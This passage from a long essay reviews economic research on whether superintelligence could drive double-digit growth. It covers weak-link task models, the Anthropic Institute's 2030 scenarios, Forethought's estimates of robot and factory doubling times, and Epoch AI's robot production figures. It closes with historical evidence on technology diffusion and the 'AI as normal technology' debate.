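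He may well be right about that, but his argument for the robots themselves is weaker. He notes that AI systems complete longer and longer computer tasks, and he claims but doesn't show that the pattern extends to physical work, where ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Still, he has found a real gap in the calibration, whose data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns across many tasks could have affected them much.

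Coey objects to the model's structure. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that in reality anyone who automated a bottleneck would make a fortune, so researchers would concentrate there. The model also can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI, because it has only one kind of idea. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that firms can accumulate by investing, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

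Directed research seems the most important of these for superintelligence, because a superintelligence that had finished with the cognitive tasks would presumably turn its research to automating the physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's calculation of free cognitive work leaves this out, and their simulations include it only as a slow by-product of general progress.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

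In September 2026 Jones, Anton Korinek and three others published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has a much shorter horizon. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, where Korinek is head of transformative AI economic studies (NPR, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026). Anthropic sells the technology the paper studies, which is worth keeping in mind, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's. Jones and Korinek have also written central works on opposite sides of this literature, Jones on weak links and Korinek on explosive growth.

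The model divides American workers into cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff, 62 percent of employment) and everyone else. AI affects only the first group. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and GDP grows 2 percent a year without AI. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it helps, and use the model to calculate growth, wages and unemployment. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

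| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks within AI's reach | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all human tasks done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| AI works alone, as a share of its use | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
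| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32 percent |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Nearly all the divergence comes after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves, spreads and raises productivity. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

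By the paper's estimates, in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human tasks and did a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. For growth to reach 15 percent in the extreme scenario, that share has to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, to 30 percent. The gain per task also has to rise from a little over half to more than double.

Less obviously, it requires enormous investment. Productivity in 2030 is only 13 percent higher than without AI, and much of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. Since the model's economy normally holds capital worth about 3.5 years of output, the extra capital is worth roughly two years of GDP. Americans would have to build it, or persuade foreigners to finance it, by January 2030. Korinek and colleagues justify a generous supply of capital by arguing that computing equipment attracts money from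 all over the world and takes only a year or two to build, but two years of GDP is still a very large sum. Potlogea and Ho found the same oddity in GATE.

GATE's default version allowed growth above 20 percent once AI could do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. In the model with weak links, AI does 30 percent of human tasks and growth still reaches 15 percent. The two models differ less about the effects of widespread automation than one might expect from the reputations of the two camps.

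In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34 percent higher because labour there has become the scarce input, or weak link.

None of these scenarios describes a superintelligence. Even in the extreme one, AI does only about half of cognitive work and has no robots. AI also adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research grows only in line with GDP and new ideas do not lead to more automation. Korinek and colleagues say that this is probably a lower bound and that the model cannot produce an explosion driven by research. They stop at 2030 largely because robotics could matter after that.

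### Would a superintelligence meet the conditions for double-digit growth?

Many people in the AI industry expect more than the extreme scenario. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and one of the company's researchers advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. But the economists Moll and Imas call double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, OODA Loop's summary of their September 2026 essay.

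That verdict covers a fixed period, and superintelligence may not arrive within it. One can accept it and still expect very fast growth afterwards. A fairer test is whether a superintelligence would meet the conditions for 15 percent growth in the Anthropic Institute's model.

By definition, a superintelligence could do practically all cognitive work, which raises the share of tasks AI could do from half to 62 percent. The other 38 percent need robots or people.

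A superintelligence would presumably also raise productivity by much more than 123 percent on the tasks it took over, but beyond a certain point, further gains on those tasks would add little to total output unless the AI could do other tasks too. In the extreme scenario, where AI does 30 percent of human tasks, a 123 percent gain on those tasks raises total output by 11 percent and an infinite gain raises it by 22 percent, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and all other inputs fixed.

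Adoption is less certain. Korinek told NPR that amazing AI would have no economic impact if nobody used it. A superintelligence could make adoption easier by learning a firm's procedures on its own, as a new employee does, so the firm would not have to rebuild them around the software. Winning a hospital board's trust or changing who is legally liable for its mistakes would be harder. Conversable Economist also includes organisational and political change among the things that could hold back the gains, and expects changes of this size to take a few decades.

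Investment is an even harder condition to meet, judging by the two years of GDP. Superintelligent engineers could design cheaper data centres and machines, but they could not make households save more. A country with high enough returns might attract foreign money, but the world as a whole would have to fund the investment from its own saving.

Displaced workers then have to find other useful work. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, because it takes time for a software engineer to retrain as an electrician. AI tutors might shorten the retraining, but if every office worker lost their job at once, the wait for an electrician's apprenticeship would be very long.

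We can easily calculate how much the last two conditions matter. In the Anthropic Institute's model economy, capital earns 40 percent of income, cognitive workers 37 percent and other workers 23 percent. Suppose a superintelligence makes all cognitive work free, with no progress in robotics.

| What adjusts | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.6 times |
| Displaced workers move into the other jobs | 2.1 times |
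| Workers move and capital grows until its return is back to normal | about 7 times |

The calculation assumes that office workers would be as good at the other jobs as the people who already do them, so the lower two rows are optimistic. Even so, a sevenfold gain is much larger than the figures usually quoted for weak links. If the economy reached it within 20 years, it would add about 10 percentage points a year to growth, with no robots and an elasticity well below one. But the capital stock would have to grow sevenfold too, which would take many decades at ordinary saving rates. Growth would also slow as the economy approached the full gain.

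So even with weak links, growth could reach double digits for a period after superintelligence. But if the elasticity is anywhere near the usual estimates, cognitive work alone can't sustain explosive growth. Machines would also have to take over most of the remaining tasks.

### Weak links that might remain

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for tasks that stay scarce. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The disagreement is about how soon robots will be good enough. A superintelligence might well settle it by designing good robots, but someone would still have to manufacture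 hundreds of millions of them.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds a cognitive task to the list: computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That is true of today's computers. A superintelligence would choose better hypotheses than we do, so this weak link disappears by definition unless people insist on keeping the decision for themselves. (Jones also warns that weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even while they delay the benefits.)

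The elasticity formula does not describe permits and inspections well, because they take time rather than labour. They still slow growth. Suppose an economy could grow 50 percent a year by investing its output in new factories, ignoring depreciation. If each factory has to wait two extra years for approval, growth falls to about 30 percent, because the factories that open each year were paid for when the economy was smaller. This loss is substantial, but it would not reduce explosive growth to ordinary growth, as an outright ban would.

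People may also want some services to come from other people. Football fans, for example, want to watch human players, even if a machine could kick the ball more accurately. If customers insisted on humans for services that now make up 10 percent of spending, then at an elasticity of 0.5 output could rise at most tenfold, or a hundredfold if everyone took such jobs. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people improved at those jobs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which spending becomes concentrated in sectors where productivity hardly grows, as it does with Trammell's string quartets.

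Land, energy and raw materials could become the binding limit once machines do all the work. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be mostly of this kind. The elasticity of substitution would still matter then, contrary to what Bayesian Investor argues, because it matters for any scarce input, human or not. If inputs that nobody can increase make up 5 percent of costs and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but less than fourfold at 0.3. Land on Earth is more or less fixed, but energy and many materials are not, since robots could build solar panels and dig mines.

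Such ceilings can be high enough to allow explosive growth before output reaches them. If output could rise 20-fold, it could grow 30 percent a year for more than eleven years.

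## Engineering estimates of how fast factories and robots could multiply

The speed of an industrial explosion depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long a self-reproducing stock of robots and factories takes to double. No such stock exists, so researchers estimate the doubling time from today's costs and production figures, adjusting them for what a superintelligence might change.

The fullest attempt is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough research note. It describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots and automated factories replace those workers, and finally very small machines take over production. In the second stage, factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that together they could reproduce everything, though no single robot would copy itself. The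 last stage relies on small things multiplying faster than large ones, as bacteria do compared with animals, partly because they can absorb material through a larger surface relative to their size.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth in factories and robots to start later than an intelligence explosion and to be slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take one to four years to double. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, while manufacturers would need years to produce the first few million humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

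### A tenfold gain from directing human workers

A superintelligence without robots could still watch and listen to workers through their phones and tell each of them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that workers become twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down.

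The figure for workers comes from studies of people doing the same job. In one study, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly one in 740, produced 1.6 times the average. In another, the figure was 1.9 times. AI coaching would therefore have to turn the average worker into one of the very best, including in strength and stamina, which coaching can't improve much. The gap could also be larger, since another study that Davidson and Hadshar cite puts the output of a worker of that rank at 25 times the median.

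For firms, a gain of two standard deviations corresponds to a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, so three is towards the top of the range. Some of the gap between good and bad firms comes from better equipment, which advice can't supply. Some must also come from better workers, whom the calculation already includes.

The doubling of the manual workforce is about right for the United States, where 62 percent of workers are in cognitive occupations. If all of them switched to manual work, there would be 2.6 times as many manual workers. Worldwide, manual workers already outnumber office workers, so their number would less than double even if every office worker switched.

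The extra workers would also have to share the existing machines. With labour's usual weight of 70 percent, doubling the amount of effective labour raises output by only 62 percent. Applying this to the gains from better workers and from more workers reduces the total gain from 12-fold to about 8-fold, or to 4.5-fold with the low figure for firms. Even a 4.5-fold gain, spread over five years, would mean physical output growing 35 percent a year. But it could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

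### How long the first doubling would take

Lasting growth therefore has to come from machines that make machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to run it. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds in a year

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $500 million of value a year takes two years to produce the equivalent of another factory. Forethought's formula for this is inverted, although its worked example is correct. Forethought also gives the 2022 totals for American manufacturing as $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, but both should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts value added that year at $2.67 trillion. According to the bureau's *Changes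 in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025), all private fixed assets in the country were worth $66.3 trillion, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is plausible. Dividing $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.67 trillion of annual value added gives about two years.

Reinvesting output immediately would shorten the doubling time somewhat, and wear and tear would lengthen it. With depreciation of 5 to 10 percent a year, the growth formula still gives a doubling time of about two years if all of the factories' output goes into expansion. If half of it did, doubling would take four to five years.

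The calculation also leaves out most of the supply chain. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from mines, power stations and railways, which need capital of their own. Across a rich economy as a whole, capital equals about three years of output rather than two, although that includes houses, which aren't used to make machines. The figure for a self-reproducing industry is probably between two and three years.

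Davidson and Hadshar correct for slow construction, which they consider a small factor, and for the cost of labour, which they put very roughly at half the total. Manufacturing wages and salaries came to $1.02 trillion in 2022, according to the bureau's *Wages and salaries* (2026). That is 38 percent of value added, before pensions and health insurance. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, the remaining value added would pay for a doubling in 3.3 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than that, and they expect the gain from running factories day and night to more than make up for the cost.

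Their largest correction is for better management by AI, which they think could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This brings the estimate down from about two years to a year or less. They base the factor on the first stage, where better workers and firms together gave a sixfold gain, but use a smaller number because building factories quickly is hard.

The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive as the average person could do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it repays its cost in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 of a year, or five months. (Forethought prints this formula upside down as well.)

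Five months is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A manufacturer that expects a factory to last ten years spreads its cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the robots would have to pay for a new set of factories every year, and the charge would be ten times as high. How much this matters depends on the factory's share of the original price:

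| Factory's share of the robot's price | Time to pay for the robots and new factories |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 months |
| 20 percent | 13 months |
| 50 percent | 19 months |
| 100 percent | 24 months |

Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks rather than one to two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because free AI labour could halve the cost of a robot if half of that cost is for human mental work.

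They put less weight on this method, which seems right. It values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. Also, if a robot earns $240,000 a year washing dishes, someone else still has to use that money to build a second robot.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives similar numbers. If a factory can copy itself in two years, and factories use three quarters of their capacity to make copies, their number doubles in about 2.5 years. A $100,000 robot that replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year pays for itself in under six months. This is not independent confirmation, since Moorhouse also commented on Forethought's draft and the methods are much the same.

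Forethought's paper gives a doubling time "on the order of a year" in its main text but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure is easier to defend, because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled only about every two years even with great demand, and the world's robots most recently took six years to double.

### How learning would speed up later doublings

The cost of most manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. Solar panels get 20 percent cheaper with each doubling, so their cost halves after about three doublings. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same stock of machines can produce twice as many of them, so their growth rate doubles rather than staying constant.

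Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Nine doublings, which multiply the stock by 512, take 5.25 years. The result changes a lot with the learning rate, and in direct proportion to the length of the first doubling:

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Nine doublings, if the first takes 1 year | Nine doublings, if the first takes 3 years |
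|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 15.75 years |
| 5 | 7 years | 21 years |
| No learning | 9 years | 27 years |

Davidson and Hadshar consider one to five doublings likely. Their evidence is learning rates from other industries, where halving the cost took 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy technologies. Their only figure for robots is one doubling, from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide the raw data.

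The figure of three comes from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research effort in the American economy from 1930 to 2015 had to double about three times for productivity to double once. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to robots by assuming that spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Solar panels also need about three doublings, which is some reassurance, though the two figures measure different things.

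In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives a range of 5 to 40 percent for the fall in cost per doubling. At 5 percent, halving the cost would take more than 13 doublings, and the acceleration would hardly matter over the first nine. But a superintelligence might learn more from each robot than human engineers do.

Learning curves are also less favourable to a whole industrial base than to a new product. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Forethought published its note, so cumulative production can quickly double many times. But humanoids contain bearings, and the world already makes tens of billions of those a year, so a few million more robots would barely move bearings along their learning curve. Factories, mines and power stations also have long production histories. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any kind of capital with a worse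 curve could hold back the rest.

A factory that costs half as much may still take just as long to build. In the table's middle row, the stock is doubling every three months by the end, which would be possible only if construction times had fallen dramatically along with costs.

### What fruit flies and rats can prove

Learning can't go on forever, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could eventually double. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, double in about six weeks in good conditions. They take a doubling time of days or weeks as a reasonable limit for robots.

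They also check whether Earth could support enough robots for the population to start doubling that fast. If 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, at 100 watts each, it could support 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as anyone has made. Extrapolating the learning curves to that number gives doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and under a second in the aggressive case. The last result strongly suggests that the extrapolation is no longer meaningful.

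Biology shows that fast reproduction is possible, but it doesn't set the maximum speed. Aircraft, for example, fly faster than birds. Evolution kept whatever survived and reproduced, and as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, it can't favor a change that is harmful at first, even if that change would lead to faster reproduction later. Some simpler organisms already multiply much faster than flies. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in under two days, and one bacterium does so in under ten minutes.

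The comparison may also overstate how fast machines could multiply. Laboratory flies eat food that people prepare for them. They are made mostly of common elements and don't need to smelt copper or etch microchips. People also couldn't instruct flies to build a power station, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that there is no "fruit-fly-readable code". The flies are therefore good evidence that the laws of physics allow a complex replicator to double in days, but almost no evidence of how fast machines made of steel, motors and chips could multiply in the first decade of an industrial explosion.

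### Robot production in 2026

The newest estimates of actual production are in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April 2026 Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
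| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is easy to misread because production started from a few hundred, and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, since they can't yet do much useful work. Robotic arms, which have done useful work in factories for decades, take eight years to double.

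Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that money is unlimited but that the engineers and managers are ordinary humans. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

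The tightest bottleneck for humanoid robots is the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, including six of one essential type. The world makes about 3 million of that type a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Cameras and batteries would be plentiful even if robot production grew to a hundred times today's level.

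Reducers are much easier to make than microchips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10 to 30 times. But robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other manufacturers adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

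Some writers expect a far larger expansion. Todd calculates that the world's car factories produce 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. At half that efficiency, they could make nearly a billion 80-kilogram robots a year, perhaps within five years of conversion. A commenter on his post objects that weight is the wrong measure because cars are simple and tolerate errors, while jointed robots are complex and need precise parts, calibration and many specialised suppliers nearby. The commenter expects scaling up to take 20 years. The reducer figures support the objection to using weight, but 20 years looks too pessimistic given how quickly Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to respond.

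At the other extreme, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, guesses in a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 10 million a year, production would have to double every eight weeks. Even in China, building a factory takes six to nine months in the best case, so his guess requires superintelligent engineers to find a much faster way to build, which he doesn't describe.

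Even 10 million robots a year would be a small start. If each did the work of six people, a year's production would match 60 million workers, compared with the billions of people who do physical jobs. But nine doublings would turn a stock of 10 million robots into about 5 billion, so the time each doubling takes matters much more than the starting number.

Price could matter as much as quantity. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports an Epoch AI result that a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year in a standard model. Forethought estimates that humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make in 2025. Todd starts from 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each, though robots at that price can't yet do general-purpose work. He finds that a thousandfold increase in production, to 10 million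 a year, would cut the cost to $10,000 at solar's learning rate. Ten million a year is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible for 2030.

### Construction, repairs and chips

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. But quick growth in the early years wouldn't confirm a robot doubling time of a year, because humanoid makers can grow by buying motors, steel and power from an industrial base thousands of times their size. Once robots make up a large part of the economy, that base has to double along with them.

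Construction delays also slow growth. Suppose a stock of machines could double in one year if new factories opened as soon as someone paid for them. If each factory takes nine months to build, close to the best Chinese times, the doubling time rises to 17 months. A two-year wait, the minimum for most new plants in the West, raises it to two years, and a five-year wait, which a mine or power station might face with permits included, raises it to about three. Delays matter more after learning has cut costs. After nine doublings at the middle learning rate, the machines could double in about six weeks without delays, but would need five months if factories still took nine months to build.

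Governments could shorten the wait by waiving permits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a single country willing to do so would soon have most of the world's industry, which would be a strong incentive. That country would still need time to pour concrete and set up production lines, and it might depend on minerals imported from countries that had kept their permit rules.

Robots also wear out. Todd assumes that a humanoid lasts three years and costs a third of its price to maintain each year. If a third of the stock wears out each year, a one-year doubling time becomes 16 months. Reliability may already have slowed the spread of some working robots. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked fine but were still not everywhere six years later, probably because they took engineering to make reliable and people to maintain,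 and profits were thin. Waymo's self-driving cars now work, but the company also needs years to expand.

A self-reproducing industry would also have to make its own AI chips. AI chip production is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours, which would just about keep pace with the faster estimates of robot growth. But robots would compete with data centres for those chips. In early 2025, Todd put the cost of running a robot's AI at up to $10 an hour, far more than the cost of its hardware or electricity. He expects better algorithms to make the AI cost negligible within six years.

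Dexterity also depends partly on chips and software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person. Surgical robots under human control can be gentler and more precise than a human hand, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how robots are controlled. A superintelligence could probably solve that part quickly. Manufacturing hands that are cheap, sensitive and tough enough for years of building work would take longer.

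### Materials, sunlight and heat

Materials would run short only after a very large expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that raising world energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and suspected deposits. Ordinary rock contains thousands of times that amount in low concentrations, and engineers might find substitutes. But people would first have to open the mines or develop the substitutes, so copper supply could slow an expansion long before stopping it.

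Energy is a firmer limit. Today's solar panels take about a year to collect the energy used to make them, so an industry that ran on them could not double much faster than once a year. Better panels or fusion power could remove this limit. Duckweed also runs on sunlight but doubles much faster, which shows how far today's panels are from the best possible.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the world uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, while about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight reach the planet. If energy use grew in step with the stock of machines, then after nine doublings of that stock it would be about 500 times today's level, equal to 6 percent of that sunlight. After 13 doublings, it would equal nearly all of it.

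Fusion would not get around this limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point. Their formula implies that this would take 13 or 14 doublings, and that nine doublings powered by fusion would warm the planet by about 6°C. Solar power would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway.

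Industry could expand further in space, where sunlight is far more plentiful. On Earth, energy limits how long an industrial explosion could last much more than whether it could start. A tenfold expansion would stay far below these limits and take only three or four doublings.

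## Historical evidence: slow diffusion and fast mobilisation

No economy has ever grown tenfold in a few years. Most powerful technologies took decades to raise output noticeably, though governments have occasionally got something built very quickly. The differences between the slow and fast cases are a better guide to how quickly superintelligence could bring change than the average speed of either group.

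### Electric factories and the wait for productivity

Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares reached 50 percent roughly two decades later. David remarks that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics, as the economist Robert Solow said of computers in 1987.

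The gains from electrification came late but were large. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. During that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent. Productivity accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

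The layout of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. An engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them only to turn sections of the old shafting, with one motor for each group of machines. The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order the work passed through them. Owners could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. But most of these gains required a new building, and replacing an old one that still worked was usually unprofitable.

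Electricity also had to become cheap. Prices fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917, as big regional utilities replaced small generators and largely escaped regulation by town governments. Then the end of mass immigration helped push real industrial wages 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier, and employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright think the boom needed these labour market changes as well as electric motors. Manufacturing productivity rose 76 percent over the decade, but productivity in the whole private economy rose only 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, because other sectors gained much less.

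Computers took similarly long to raise productivity growth, and the gain was smaller. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, but American labour productivity grew only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. It then grew nearly 3 percent a year until about 2004, before slowing again. Firms may have needed those decades to reorganise around computers, as they had with electricity, which would explain why the boom came late. Jones and Tonetti's weak links suggest that the boom may have been small because computers did too little of the work to raise growth further.

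### How long technologies take to cross borders

Economists have also measured how long technologies take to reach other countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The median adoption lag was 35 years. In the version they published in 2010, the average is 45 years.

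Comin and Hobijn use the shape of the curve showing a technology's later use, rather than recorded dates, to estimate when it arrived in a country. They discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because those implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

Adoption lags have shortened over time. A technology invented ten years later reached countries about 4.3 years faster, and this held both before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy.

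| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power and electric cars are recent inventions, but their lags are similar to those of nineteenth-century technologies. They had to become much cheaper, and they needed their own factories and equipment. 4G's lag was short because it was an upgrade to existing mobile networks, and because the study counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. If AI follows this pattern, software should cross borders almost at once, while robots should take much longer.

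Adoption lags don't measure how much people use a technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Generative AI is also used lightly in the United States, where about 40 percent of adults use it but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

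### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly too. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to agree. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century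 technology although everybody can see the drawbacks. The pace of adoption also limits invention, because AI that has already learned from the internet now has to learn from use in the real world. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

If they are right, a more capable model does not remove the obstacles, because these are outside the model. Their guide applies this even to AI that improves itself. Rewriting its own code doesn't give a system permission to run a hospital or data about patients nobody has treated yet.

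However, their original essay describes a world with advanced AI but no superintelligence. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and say they do not know what would come after the world they describe. So we can't determine from the essay how quickly a superintelligence would change the economy.

They later conceded more about self-improvement. In 2025 they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says their framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This is a big exception because the other side expects an intelligence explosion. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. In an interview the same year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t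 All That Revolutionary*, he still expects the transformation to take decades.

In September 2026 Narayanan gave a more specific reason. He was responding to some readers who saw an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's chart of how much of its own research AI was leading. He argued that even AI able to do every task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden jump, because people would hand over whatever they could specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cited programming as a precedent, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but teams ship software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear.

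This is a reasonable description of 2026, but a superintelligence could presumably do the work in between as well. Narayanan's better argument is that people may want to keep some of that work to stay in control. He calls the human bottleneck a good thing and says human control could break down if self-improvement becomes fully closed-loop.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the newest statement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now treat the bottlenecks as something to work on. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, the next step is to ask whether regulators could make trials faster. They distinguish their view from the belief, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence would obliterate every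 bottleneck.

### Could AI do the reorganising?

Unlike an electric motor, a superintelligence could design the factory that would make the best use of it, rewrite the procedures, train the staff and answer their questions at any hour. If reorganisation mostly depends on knowing what to do, we can learn little about AI from the historical lags. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

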